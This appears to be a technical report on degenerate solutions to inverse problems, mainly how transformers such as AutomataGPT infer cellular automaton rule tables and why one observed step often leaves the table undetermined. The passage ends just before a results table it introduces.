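# Degenerate solutions to inverse problems: when a learned model recovers a different rule that reproduces the same observed dynamics

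## Recovering a rule from observed behaviour

Different rules can produce the same observations. The sequence 2, 4, 8 fits both "double each time" and "add 2, then 4, then 6". The next term distinguishes the two rules, since doubling gives 16 and adding 6 gives 14. Anyone who names the rule before seeing that term is guessing, although most people would answer "doubling" without feeling that they had guessed.

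Scientists often try to work out the rule behind a system from its behaviour. They might infer a law of force from the motion of planets, a list of reactions from chemical concentrations, a wiring diagram from recordings of neurons, or an agent's goals from its choices. They now often do this with a learned model, such as a neural network, that takes in the observations and returns a rule. The returned rule can match every observation and still differ from the one that produced them.

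### Forward and inverse problems

Solving a forward problem means working out what happens next from a rule and a starting state. For example, the rule "double each time" and a start at 2 give 4, 8, 16 and so on. Solving an inverse problem means working out the rule from what happened. The labels are partly a matter of habit, and Almasy (2007) observes in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* that people usually call whichever problem they studied first "direct". The difference in difficulty is more important, because the forward problem usually has one stable answer and the inverse problem often does not.

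Textbooks write the relation as f = Au, where u is the unknown, A is the forward process and f is the data. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (Bednarski and Roith, 2025) works through a standard example, the medical CT scan, where u is the density of the body at each point, A is the passage of X-rays through it, and f is the strength of the rays that come out on the far side. When the unknown is a rule, A means "run the rule from the starting state", and f is the trajectory, the sequence of states it produces. Most of the textbook theory assumes A is linear, so that doubling the unknown doubles the data. Running a rule is seldom linear in that sense (the rule "multiply by a" turns 2 into 2a, then 2a², then 2a³), so the theorems are less likely than the vocabulary to apply to rules.

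The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard supplied the usual test of whether a problem is in good order. A problem is well-posed if

- a solution exists,
- the solution is unique, and
- the solution changes continuously with the data, so that a small enough change in the data makes only a small change in the solution.

A problem is ill-posed if a solution does not exist, is not unique, or does not depend continuously on the data. According to *Blindspots of empiricism in the discovery of chaos theory* (2026), Hadamard's early work included only existence and uniqueness, and he came to stress continuity later. By his lectures of 1923, he held that a problem whose answer depends on unobservably small differences does not correspond to a physical question.

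Inverse problems can fail the conditions of existence, uniqueness and continuity. Existence fails when noise pushes the measurements to values that no u could have produced. Bednarski and Roith illustrate a failure of continuity with the task of recovering a function's slope from measurements of the function. If the measurements contain a small ripple of height δ that completes k cycles over the interval, the error in the slope has height 2πkδ, so a ripple too small to see can make the slope badly wrong if k is large enough. Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025), in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*, report that continuity is the first condition to fail in many practical linear problems, and that uniqueness often fails too when there are few measurements.

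The puzzle of 2, 4, 8 fails only the uniqueness condition. At least two rules fit the numbers, and the numbers are exact, so there is no noise to amplify.

More data of the same kind does not always restore uniqueness. Coherent diffraction imaging, a technique for picturing very small objects, records only the intensity of the wave that an object scatters. Bednarski and Roith note that moving the object sideways leaves the recorded pattern unchanged. A longer exposure therefore gives a cleaner pattern but does not help locate the object.

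### The consistent set

Some notation makes this exact. Let the rule class F be the set of rules that the learner is allowed to consider, and let D be the observations. The consistent set C(D) contains every rule in F that reproduces D:

C(D) = { r in F : r reproduces every observation in D }

Machine-learning textbooks know it as the version space.

If F is the set of all rules of the form "multiply by a, then add b", and D contains only the terms 2 and 4, a rule is consistent whenever 2a + b = 4. Doubling is consistent (a = 2, b = 0), but so are "add 2" (a = 1, b = 2), "triple and subtract 2" (a = 3, b = −2) and infinitely many others. Schönlieb and Shumaylov use this situation, one equation with two unknowns, as their example of non-uniqueness. The third term, 8, adds the equation 4a + b = 8, and only doubling satisfies both.

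For noise-free data and a fixed F, new observations can remove rules from C(D) but cannot add any. If D′ is D plus the new observations, any rule that reproduces D′ also reproduces D, so every rule in C(D′) is also in C(D).

Both provisos are needed. With noisy data, people often accept a rule when its average error is low enough, so they can reject a rule after the first few measurements and accept it once later ones fit it well. Widening F can also add rules to the consistent set. "Add 2, then 4, then 6" does not have the form "multiply by a, then add b", so admitting such rules takes the consistent set for 2, 4, 8 from one member back up to two.

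Further observations cannot enlarge the set of rules consistent with the data, but they may not shrink it either. If the doubling rule starts at 0, the trajectory is 0, 0, 0, 0, and multiplying by any other number gives the same trajectory. A million more terms would not rule out any of these rules. A second trajectory that starts at 2 and moves to 4 rules out all of them except doubling in a single step. The two trajectories differ in coverage, which is how much of what a rule must specify appears in the observations, and a long trajectory can have very poor coverage.

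The true rule is the one that generated the observations D, and C(D) is the set of candidate rules that reproduce D. A degenerate solution is any rule in C(D) other than the true rule. The true rule is identifiable from D when it is the only rule in C(D). *AutomataGPT* (Berkovich, David and Buehler, 2025) uses "degenerate solutions" in this sense for a model that infers the rules of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by one shared table.

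Identifiability depends on F as much as on D. Suppose the true rule behind 2, 4, 8 is the growing additions, and the learner considers only rules of the form "multiply by a, then add b". Then C(D) contains only doubling, which is wrong. A single remaining rule is good evidence only if there is reason to think that F contains the true rule. Almasy remarks that one can often force existence and uniqueness by enlarging or reducing the space of solutions. This is mathematically correct, but a unique rule obtained by shrinking F is no more credible than the reasons for excluding the other rules.

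In this report, a degenerate solution is a rule that reproduces the observations but differs from the rule that generated them. It can be as detailed as the true rule. Machine-learning researchers often use "degenerate" for trivial or collapsed solutions, such as a network that gives the same output for every input, or an all-zero answer that satisfies an equation without carrying any information. The sense used here is closer to that of physics, where degenerate states are distinct states with the same energy. A trivial solution that happens to reproduce the observations can be degenerate in both senses.

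### Where a wrong rule comes from

If C(D) has several members, the observations do not determine the rule, and even the best possible learner may return the wrong one. Only the right kind of further observations, or an assumption from outside the data, can narrow the set.

Noise can also hide the difference between two rules that exact data would tell apart. Starting from 2, doubling gives 4 and then 8, while multiplying by 2.001 gives 4.002 and then 8.008. An observer who reads each term to the nearest tenth sees 4.0 and 8.0 in both cases. *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (2026) makes the same point about systems of linear equations. Such a system can have a guaranteed, unique solution and still be useless in practice if it has a large condition number, which measures how strongly the system can magnify errors in the data. More precise instruments help here, and observing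 more terms may help too, since the fifth term reads 32.0 under doubling and 32.1 under the other rule.

A learner can also return the wrong rule when the data determine the right one, perhaps because its design cannot express the right rule or because its training went badly. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) isolates this kind of error in small transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) tested on cellular automata. The researchers discarded every test trajectory in which the rows given to the model lacked some local pattern of cells. In the remaining trajectories, the given rows determine the whole update table of a deterministic automaton, so any wrong prediction is the model's error and not a result of missing data.

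If a model recovers the true rule 80% of the time, the other 20% could come from observations that fit more than one rule, from noise, or from a weak learner. The accuracy figure alone doesn't distinguish between these causes. To find out which, one must compute the set of rules that fit the observations, or choose tests where only one rule fits.

### What picks one rule from many

When several rules fit the observations, the learner's bias determines which one it returns. Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any ground for choosing one generalisation over another apart from strict consistency with the examples. They divide bias into representational bias, which determines the rules a learner can consider, and procedural bias, which determines the ones it prefers. In the notation above, representational bias sets F, and procedural bias determines which rule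 in C(D) the learner returns. Once F is fixed, "inductive bias" means procedural bias, a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same observations.

When several rules fit the observations, researchers sometimes state explicitly which kind they prefer. For noisy or partial recordings of a cellular automaton, *Cellular Automata* (2026) suggests preferring rules in which each cell depends on few neighbours. In a neural network, the preference is implicit. It depends on the architecture, the training data and the details of the training procedure, and seemingly unimportant choices can change it.

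D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but was not used in training. They took deep-learning pipelines from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of clinical events from health records, and varied arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The resulting models matched one another on held-out data but performed differently on stress tests, which are inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. Some models did well where others did badly, whereas if the stress tests were merely harder, one would expect all the models to get worse by the same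 amount. Held-out data could not have revealed these differences, because it was the same kind of data the models had already fitted.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the wrong predictor fits the data better. In one well-known example, a classifier of skin lesions relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink helped to predict the label, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse. When a pipeline is underspecified, a predictor with the right structure may be just as accurate as the wrong one, but nothing in the pipeline favours it.

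An inductive bias can lead a learner to the true rule even when the data do not identify it. People who answer "doubling" to 2, 4, 8 are usually right, because the people who set such puzzles often choose doubling. This success depends on the bias matching the way the rules are chosen, so the learner may fail on rules from a different source.

### Two ways to score a returned rule

Exact recovery means that the returned rule equals the true rule. Functional accuracy is how well the returned rule reproduces the observed behaviour, whether or not it is the true one. In one task of *TACIT Benchmark* (2026), a set of visual reasoning puzzles, the model is given the first and last states of a cellular automaton and the number of steps between them, and must supply the update table. The scoring compares that table with the true one entry by entry. A table that turns the first state into the last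 in the given number of steps would get full marks for functional accuracy, but it is marked wrong if any entry differs from the true table, even if nothing in the puzzle ruled it out.

A rule with perfect functional accuracy that fails exact recovery is a degenerate solution. A rule with 99.9% functional accuracy is not, because it contradicts some of the observations and so lies outside the consistent set. A functional accuracy figure is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts cells or whole trajectories. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) describes a task in which a model predicts eight frames of an 8 × 8 grid, or 512 cells. If each cell is right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the whole prediction is right with probability 0.999⁵¹², or about 0.60.

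### When a degenerate solution matters

A degenerate solution is harmless if it is only used to make predictions under the conditions already observed. If a system always starts at 0 and stays there, "triple each time" predicts it as well as "double each time" does. But "the same conditions" must be defined strictly. In a sequence that begins 2, 4, 8, the fourth term is a new condition even though it comes from the same system and trajectory, because the first three terms do not determine it.

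The rules can give different results under new conditions, as they do when the system starts at 2 instead of 0. They can also differ under an intervention, which means deliberately setting or disturbing part of the system and observing what follows. Suppose someone changes the second term of the sequence from 4 to 5. Doubling then gives 10 as the third term, while the growing additions give 5 + 4 = 9. Without the change, both rules give 8, so the third term cannot distinguish them.

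The difference between the two rules matters for explanation even if both always predict correctly. Under the doubling rule, growth depends on the current size, as with bacteria in a dish, while under the rule of growing additions it follows a timetable regardless of size. To slow the growth, someone would act on the size in the first case and on the timetable in the second. In some systems, two rules agree on everything the instruments record, from every starting state, and differ only in parts that nobody has measured. Passively observing the recorded quantities will then never distinguish them.

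## A transformer that infers cellular automaton rules from one time step

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at the same time by the same rule. In one simple two-dimensional kind, each cell is live (1) or dead (0), and its next state depends only on its current state and how many of the eight cells around it are live. A cell is either live or dead and has from 0 to 8 live neighbours, so it can be in 18 situations. The rule is a table that gives the next state for each situation. Each of the 18 entries can be 0 or 1, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible rules.

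The best-known of them is Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, and every other cell is dead at the next step.

| Live neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state of a dead cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next state of a live cell | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

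Running a cellular automaton forward means looking up each cell's next state in a rule table. The inverse problem is to fill in that table from two successive frames. Each cell supplies one entry, because the first frame shows the states of the cell and its neighbors, and the second shows the cell's next state. But many cells supply the same entry, and some entries may remain unfilled.

In Life, a 2 × 2 block of live cells on an otherwise empty grid stays unchanged. Each live cell has three live neighbours, and each dead cell has two, one or none, so the two frames determine four of the rule table's 18 entries. The other 14 can take either value, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 tables reproduce the step.

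If the first frame contains m of the 18 situations, 2^(18 − m) rule tables are consistent with the observed step. Berkovich and colleagues give this formula and illustrate it with Life. They built a second table by reversing every entry in Life's table that a sparse first frame did not use. Both tables produced the same second frame from that sparse frame, but they gave different results from denser first frames.

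### AutomataGPT

In June 2025 Berkovich and colleagues introduced AutomataGPT, a small transformer trained to solve this inverse problem. A journal version with further experiments followed in April 2026. The input is a starting frame and the frame one step later, both on a 16 × 16 grid whose edges wrap around so that every cell has eight neighbours. The output is a table of 36 symbols, two for each entry. One symbol marks whether the next state is dead and the other whether it is live, so the model can return an invalid table in which an entry is marked as both or neither.

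The researchers generated each rule by setting each of its 18 entries to 0 or 1 with equal probability. For each starting state, they drew a density between 0 and 1 and made each cell live with that probability. David (2025), one of the three researchers, explains in *Noah David Senior Thesis 2025* that they did this so the share of live cells would range evenly from 0% to 100% instead of clustering around half.

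They trained three versions of the model from scratch, on 2, 10 and 100 rules. The largest training set had a million examples, with 10,000 starting states for each of its 100 rules, but those rules are only about 0.04% of the 262,144 possible rules. They tested all three versions on the same 200 samples, two starting states for each of 100 rules absent from the training data.

Separate versions of AutomataGPT were trained on the forward problem, which is to predict the next frame from the rule table and the starting frame. The version trained on 100 rules got all 256 cells right in 197 of 200 tests. Unlike the inverse problem, which often has many right answers, the forward problem always has exactly one.

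### How much of the table one step shows

Suppose each cell in the starting state is independently live with probability 1/2. The probability that a cell and all eight of its neighbours are dead is (1/2)⁹ = 1/512. The probability that a cell is dead and has k live neighbours is C(8, k)/512, because there are C(8, k) ways to place them. If we also treat the 256 neighbourhoods as independent, an entry whose situation has probability q stays unseen with probability (1 − q)²⁵⁶.

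| Live neighbours | Entries | Probability per cell, for each entry | Average number of cells out of 256 | Chance that the entry stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 4 | 1/512 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 or 7 | 4 | 8/512 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 2 or 6 | 4 | 28/512 | 14 | under 0.001% |
| 3 or 5 | 4 | 56/512 | 28 | negligible |
| 4 | 2 | 70/512 | 35 | negligible |

On average, about 2.5 of the 18 entries are unseen (4 × 0.61 + 4 × 0.018). Only about 2% of starting states show all 18.

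Any method has to guess the entries that the start does not show. The researchers drew each entry independently and uniformly at random, so the visible entries give no information about the others, and each guess is right half the time. With u unseen entries, the best possible method returns the exact table with probability (1/2)ᵘ. The average of this probability over random starts is the product of 1 − p/2 over all entries, where p is an entry's chance of staying unseen. That product is about 0.23, so no method could recover the exact table more than about 23% of the time.

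Neighbourhoods overlap, which shifts these figures somewhat. For example, an all-dead 3 × 3 block makes another beside it more likely, so these blocks cluster and more grids have none than calculated. Berkovich and colleagues use the same approximation to predict how many situations a start will contain. They checked it against 30 random starts at each of many densities and grid sizes, and the averages were close to the prediction.

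The varied densities matter more. If only a tenth of the cells are live, almost no cells have many live neighbours, and the same calculation gives between nine and ten unseen entries. The chance of recovering the exact table then falls below 0.2%. Averaged over all densities from 0 to 1, about six entries are unseen and the chance of exact recovery is at most roughly 7%.

On a larger grid of 64 × 64 cells at half density, one step almost always determines the whole rule table, because each of the four rarest entries has only about a 0.03% chance of not appearing. AutomataGPT's task is ambiguous because its initial grids are small and often have many more cells in one state than the other.

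### When no table fits

The count assumes that the true rule is one of the 262,144 tables. Berkovich and colleagues also tested the model on systems for which this is false. They ran Life for one step but reversed a cell's new state depending on whether an odd or even number of randomly chosen distant cells were live. They used 1 to 16 distant cells, with 64 random starts for each setting. The share of cells that the inferred tables predicted correctly dropped sharply with even one distant cell. The researchers conclude that the model can infer rules only when the underlying system is local.

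Any method would show some of that drop. In these systems, two cells that match the same table entry can have different next states because of cells far away. When that happens, no 18-entry table reproduces the second frame. This is easier to notice than a degenerate solution, because tallying the cells reveals the contradiction.

Accuracy stayed higher when the extra cells came from the eight immediate neighbours. When all eight are used, the alteration depends only on whether the number of live neighbours is odd, so the altered rule can still be written as an ordinary table. At least one setting in the experiment therefore stayed inside the rule class.

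The researchers also reduced solutions of the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how a mixture separates into two phases, to grids of zeros and ones, and the model returned a table for them. The table approximated the separation for a short time and then drifted away from it. No 18-entry table generated these grids, so the returned table can be judged only by how well, and for how long, it approximates them.

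### The two scores

The researchers scored each inferred table in two ways. Their "rules matrix inference accuracy", or rule score for short, is

- 1 if the table reproduces the second frame exactly,
- 0 if the table is invalid, and
- (correct symbols)/36 otherwise.

They applied the inferred table to the starting state and compared the result with the true second frame. Their "inferred rules matrix application accuracy", or application score, is the number of correct cells divided by 256, or 0 if the table is invalid.

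The application score measures functional accuracy on the one step that the model has already seen. The first line of the rule score's definition gives a score of 1 to any table that reproduces this step perfectly, even if it differs from the original rule. For the 2 × 2 block, a table that agrees with Life on the four visible entries and disagrees on the other 14 gets a rule score of 1. The researchers chose this definition to avoid penalising the model for finding such alternatives. That is reasonable when the data cannot distinguish between the tables, but a score of 1 then means only that the table belongs to the consistent set.

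It also means that ambiguity never lowers the model's score. A short program without any learning could go through the 256 cells, record the next state for each situation that occurs, and fill the remaining entries at random. Its table would always reproduce the second frame, so it would score 1 on both measures in every test. Any AutomataGPT score below 1 is therefore due to the model's own errors.

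A random valid table gets about half of its entries right, so 0.5 is roughly the floor for both scores. David gives averages for all three versions:

| Training rules | Average rule score | Average application score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The paper's headline figures for the best version are 82% and 96%. The application scores in the paper and the thesis nearly agree, but the rule scores are ten points apart. The gap between the two scores widens with more training rules in the paper, but shrinks from eight points to three in the thesis. Invalid tables become more common between 2 and 10 training rules in the paper, but fall from about 10% to 6% in the thesis. The thesis is also inconsistent about the forward problem, giving the two-rule version an average accuracy of 63% in the text and 53% in a caption. Its figures are best taken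 as a rough guide. In both sources, training on more rules raised both scores, and the version with 100 rules was much the best.

### What the 82% measures

The 82% that the abstract calls an "exact rules-matrix match" cannot be the share of tests in which the model returned the true table, though most readers would take it that way. Given the number of unseen entries, even a perfect method would recover the true table in only about 7% of tests with these starts, and in only 23% if every start were half live.

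The 82% could also be the share of tests in which the inferred table reproduced the second frame, since all of those get a perfect rule score. A later experiment in the journal version makes this unlikely. Berkovich and colleagues gave the 100-rule version 50 new samples, and its table reproduced the second frame in 20 of them, compared with about 41 expected at a rate of 82%. David puts the share of perfect tables at almost 50%, which is also far from 82%.

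The remaining interpretation is that 82% is the average rule score, just as 96% is the average application score. This is consistent with 40% of tables scoring 1 if the others average about 0.70. By the same calculation, the others' application scores average about 0.93. These are estimates because they combine results from two sets of samples, but they should be fairly close for a typical failed table, which has five or six of its 18 entries wrong and still gets about 93% of the cells right.

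That combination is possible only if most of the wrong entries apply to few cells or none. Five wrong entries of average frequency would give the wrong value for more than a quarter of the grid.

So the 82% combines full credit for tables that fit the step perfectly, whatever their other entries, with partial credit for tables that do not. The journal version adds a "strict" rule score, the number of correct symbols divided by 36, with no bonus for reproducing the frame. Only a strict score of 1 means exact recovery. A test can also remove the ambiguity beforehand or measure it. *Spatial Induction Heads* removes it by discarding trajectories that lack some pattern. Lžičař's *CellARC*, a rule-induction benchmark, measures it with diagnostics that distinguish ambiguous evidence from model failure.

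### Creative solutions or forced guesses

Berkovich and colleagues noticed that a wrong rule table could still produce largely correct frames, and they suggest that the model becomes more "creative" as it trains on more rules. As evidence, they measured how far each test rule was from the two closest training rules, in one case by counting the entries that differ, and checked whether this distance predicted the scores.

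For the 100-rule version, distance accounted for about 10% of the variation in the rule score (R² = 0.10) and none in the application score (R² = 0.00). Inferred tables tended to be further from the true rule when that rule was unlike the training rules, but they reproduced the second frame just as well. The researchers conclude that the model finds creative solutions for unfamiliar systems without losing accuracy, and that their best model has virtually no inductive bias in this respect.

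A simpler explanation is that the model has to fill in entries that the frames don't reveal, and no other explanation is possible for a table that reproduces the second frame. All cells in a given situation have the same next state, which the second frame shows, so a table with a different value for that entry would get all of those cells wrong. Any table that reproduces the whole frame must therefore agree with the true table on every visible entry, and the two can differ only on situations that don't occur in the first frame. A degenerate solution here is the same partial table with the blanks filled in differently, and the coin-tossing program produces such solutions too.

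The regressions are not evidence against this, because they include no degenerate solutions in this sense. The researchers left out all scores of 0 and 1 to avoid floor and ceiling effects. Every table that reproduces the second frame scores 1 on both measures, so this removed all the tables that fit. The remaining tables were valid but contradict the observed step. The paper uses "degenerate" loosely enough to include them when their frames are "somewhat accurate".

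Forced guesses can also explain the pattern among the remaining tables. If the model fills the blanks with values that resemble its training tables, its guesses will be right more often when the true rule is close to one of those tables. The rule score will then fall with distance, but the application score will not, because no cell uses the blank entries. Mistakes on rare but visible entries have a similar effect, since each lowers the rule score by an eighteenth but may make only a few of the 256 cells wrong. If this explanation is right, the R² of 0.10 is weak evidence of an inductive bias towards the training rules.

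It is hard to conclude much from correlations this weak. With 100 random training rules, the nearest one to a random test rule differs from it in three, four or five of the 18 entries more than 90% of the time, so distance varies too little to predict much. With only two training rules, the distances vary more. The researchers take the drop in R² from the 2-rule version to the 100-rule version as a sign of growing generality. It may partly be one, since the scores improved so much, but the narrower range of distances would also lower R².

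One could test this explanation by comparing the error rates in each inferred table for entries whose neighbourhoods appear in the starting state and entries whose neighbourhoods do not. If the model only guesses the unseen entries, about half of them should be wrong in the tables that reproduce the observed step. If it tends to copy training rules, the unseen entries should match the nearest training table more often than chance. The journal version moves towards the simpler explanation, stating that "degeneracy is induced by the data, not by the model", although it keeps the passages on creativity.

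### Longer orbits

The difference between a degenerate table and the true one starts to matter when the automaton runs for another step. Berkovich and colleagues took the 20 tables that reproduced the second frame, ran each for 100 steps from the same start, and compared the results with the true trajectories.

Most of the tables were reliable only for the second frame. Accuracy usually fell sharply at the third frame and settled by the tenth at about 0.5, the agreement expected between two unrelated grids if half the cells in at least one of them are live. Two tables never diverged from the true orbit, and another got worse but later recovered.

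The early failures are consistent with unseen entries. The second frame can contain situations that were missing from the first, and the inferred table then has to apply an entry that the model guessed. A single wrong guess can cause many errors. Suppose a table matches Life except that a dead cell with no live neighbours becomes live. A half-live start has about a 61% chance of not revealing the error, but once the true orbit contains patches of empty space, the wrong table fills them with live cells. This may be why there was no clear relation between a table's strict score and how well it tracked the orbit, since the number of wrong entries matters less than how often the orbit uses them.

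The two tables that stayed correct for all 100 steps may be exact recoveries. Two out of 50 is 4%, which is consistent with a ceiling of about 7%. They could also be degenerate solutions whose wrong entries were never used.

If missing situations cause the problem, more frames should help, because each new frame acts as another start and may show situations that earlier frames lacked. The researchers conjecture that longer orbits would shrink the space of degenerate solutions and make AutomataGPT better at inferring the true table. They add that a longer orbit generally increases coverage, but that this is not guaranteed for every rule and start. They did not test the conjecture with AutomataGPT, which takes only two frames as input, but they plan to train and evaluate later versions on sequences of several steps.

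## Whether watching a cellular automaton for longer settles its rule

Berkovich and colleagues expect longer orbits to leave fewer degenerate solutions. Whether they do depends on how often later frames contain situations that earlier ones lacked, which varies with the automaton and its starting state.

### When every step shows something new

In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) used one-dimensional automata, which are rows of cells instead of grids. Each row had 20 cells, and a cell's next state depended on its current state and those of the two cells on each side (a radius of 2). Five binary cells can form 2⁵ = 32 patterns. The rule table lists the next state for each pattern, so it has 32 entries, and there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. Burtsev drew a random rule and a random initial state for each sample, and tested the models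 on rules absent from training.

To estimate how many steps reveal the whole table, Burtsev used the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random coupons someone must collect to own every kind. Suppose there are N equally likely patterns and each cell shows one of them independently. Once j patterns have appeared, the next cell shows a new one with probability (N − j)/N, so the average wait for a new one is N/(N − j) cells. Adding up the waits gives

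N(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ N(ln N + 0.577) cells.

A row of W cells supplies W patterns per step, and N is 2^(2r+1) for radius r, so the average number of steps is

T_min = 2^(2r+1) (ln 2^(2r+1) + 0.577) / W.

For radius 2 and width 20, this is 32 × 4.04/20, or about 6.5 time steps. The estimate is consistent with Burtsev's model, whose accuracy at predicting the next row stopped improving after about 8 time steps of input.

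Despite its name, T_min is an average. Under the same assumptions, all 32 patterns appear within 6.5 steps only about 60% of the time. Burtsev's main experiments used ten rows, or nine steps, which raises the figure to about 90%.

Observing all 18 entries of the previous section's table takes longer than its size suggests, because the situations it lists are not equally likely. In a random grid where each cell is live with probability 1/2, each of the four rarest situations has probability 1/512 per cell. Seeing all four takes 512 × (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 1,067 cells on average, or a little over four 16 × 16 grids. After ten fresh grids, each of the four has only a 0.7% chance of remaining unseen, so the chance of having seen the whole table is about 97%.

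These calculations assume that each step shows fresh random patterns. That is true of a random starting frame, but later frames are produced by the rule. In the Game of Life, a half-live random grid is only about 27% live after one step. If those live cells were still scattered independently, a live cell with eight live neighbours would be about 230 times rarer than in the starting grid. A second frame is therefore a poor substitute for a second random start, at least for learning what the rule does to cells with many live neighbours.

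### A lone glider

The glider is a pattern of five live cells in Life that reappears every four steps, shifted by one cell diagonally. One of its shapes is a row of three live cells, with a fourth above the right-hand end and a fifth diagonally above that, over the middle of the row. One step later it has a different shape, and the remaining two shapes of the cycle are mirror images of these. Counting neighbours on an otherwise empty grid gives every situation the glider can show:

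| | Live neighbours of its live cells | Live neighbours of the dead cells |
|---|---|---|
| Starting shape | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| One step later | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The whole cycle therefore shows ten entries, for live cells with 1 to 4 live neighbours and dead cells with 0 to 5, and all ten appear in the first two steps. The other eight entries, for live cells with 0 or 5 to 8 live neighbours and dead cells with 6 to 8, never appear. They can take any values, so 2⁸ = 256 rules reproduce the glider forever, provided the grid is large enough that the glider never meets itself around the edges.

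Catagolue's *Glider (xq4_153)*, an entry in an online census of Life patterns, gives the range of rules in which the glider works, from b3aijns2ae3jnr to b2ikn34-r5-n678s0234-k5678. The digits after "b" are the neighbour counts at which a dead cell becomes live, those after "s" are the counts at which a live cell survives, and the letters limit a count to particular arrangements of the neighbours. A count is completely open if it is absent from the first rule and appears without letters in the second. The open counts are 6, 7 and 8 for dead cells and 0, 5, 6, 7 and 8 for live cells, which are the same eight entries.

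The letters also show how much the answer depends on the rule class. If a rule can depend on how the neighbours are arranged, but must treat rotations and reflections of an arrangement as the same, its table has 102 entries. According to Catagolue's range, the glider fixes 20 of them. The other 82 can take either value, so 2⁸² rules reproduce the glider.

One of the 256 rules is HighLife, which differs from Life in a single entry. LifeWiki's *HighLife/Snippet* gives its rule as B36/S23, which means that dead cells become live with three or six live neighbours and live cells survive with two or three. According to LifeWiki, Life's most common stationary, oscillating and moving patterns behave identically in both, including the block, the beehive, the blinker, the glider and three larger spaceships. Someone could record each of these alone for years and still not know which rule was running.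 But HighLife also has a simple pattern that copies itself, which is the main reason people study it.

Telling the two rules apart requires a dead cell with exactly six live neighbours. Two parallel rows of three live cells, with one empty row between them, have such a cell at their centre. After one step, HighLife produces a column of five live cells, while Life produces the same column with the middle cell dead.

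### Why a new start can do what more time cannot

A deterministic automaton on a finite grid has finitely many states, so it must eventually repeat one. After that it cycles through the same states and shows nothing new about its rule. A 16 × 16 grid has 2²⁵⁶ states, so the first repeat could in principle take longer than anyone can watch, but it often happens quickly. In Life, a lone block repeats after one step and shows only four of the rule's 18 entries. Under the rule whose 18 entries are all 0, every grid is dead after one step, and later frames show only dead cells with no live neighbours.

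*Cellular Automata* describes Stephen Wolfram's informal division of automata by their long-run behaviour. Some settle into a uniform state, some into simple repeating patterns, some stay chaotic, and some produce moving structures that interact for a long time. Automata that settle or repeat soon stop providing new evidence about their rule. Chaotic ones are more likely to keep providing it, but even they may never produce a particular crowded neighbourhood. Some automata also have "Garden of Eden" states, which no state leads to, so an observer can see one only if the automaton starts there.

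The rule does not affect the starting frame. If each cell of a 16 × 16 grid starts live with a fixed probability strictly between 0 and 1, every situation has some probability q > 0 of occurring at a given cell. If we treat neighbourhoods as independent, the chance that a given situation is missing from n such starts is (1 − q)^(256n), which approaches zero as n grows, whatever the rule. Watching one trajectory for longer does not guarantee this, because the rule determines the later frames.

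A new starting state helps only if it produces situations that earlier runs did not. A glider in another corner shows the same ten table entries. An experimenter who can choose the starting state needs only one, because some 16 × 16 grids contain all 18 situations, and a single step from such a grid determines the table.

Watching for longer is more useful when the rule itself is random. In the stochastic automata of *Spatial Induction Heads*, each pattern of neighbours fixes only the probabilities of the next states, so one sighting doesn't settle an entry in the rule table, and repeated sightings add information. With two states and a uniform prior over the probability of a live cell, the best estimate of that probability after seeing a pattern n times, k of them followed by a live cell, is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The estimate is 0.75 for a pattern followed by a live cell in eight cases out of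 ten, and it stays at 1/2 for a pattern that never appears.

### Eight frames on a small grid

In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Shaoyang Guo and Ziming Liu measured how often a short recording does not determine the frames that follow. A model sees eight frames of an 8 × 8 grid and predicts the next eight, a prediction they call a rollout. The rules are the same 262,144 tables that AutomataGPT uses, split at random into training and held-out halves.

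In unfiltered data, 33% of trajectories from held-out rules later use a situation that did not appear in the first eight frames. Filling in the unseen entries at random would still give the right continuation with probability 0.81, averaged over all trajectories. Guo and Liu set the detectors of a convolutional network by hand so that it only tallies what followed each situation. This network correctly completed 80% of the unfiltered rollouts and 100% of those that used only situations already shown. A model can therefore score 80% on unfiltered data without making any avoidable mistakes.

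In many of the other two thirds of trajectories, the eight observed frames probably still leave some entries of the rule table undetermined, but the next eight frames don't use those entries, so a short forecast can be certain even though the rule is not. Eight frames contain seven steps, and seven fresh half-live 8 × 8 grids would show the entire table only about 12% of the time.

Guo and Liu tested models at four levels:

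- Level 1 always uses the Game of Life, so a model can learn the rule during training.
- Level 2 uses new trajectories from rules in the training half.
- Level 3 uses held-out rules, so the eight frames have to supply the rule.
- Level 4 also uses held-out rules, but the frames lack an entry that the continuation needs.

At the first three levels, the researchers kept only trajectories in which the observed frames show every situation that comes up later. At level 4, they made up for the missing entry by restricting the rule class to 2¹⁶ possible tables. In this class, when a cell has three or four live neighbours, its next state if live is always the opposite of its next state if dead. The frames show one of these two cases, and a model that has learned the restriction can infer the other.

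The table gives the percentage of rollouts in which all 512 predicted cells were correct, averaged over three training runs. The convolutional network scans the grid with small filters, and the diffusion model starts from noise and refines all eight future frames together.

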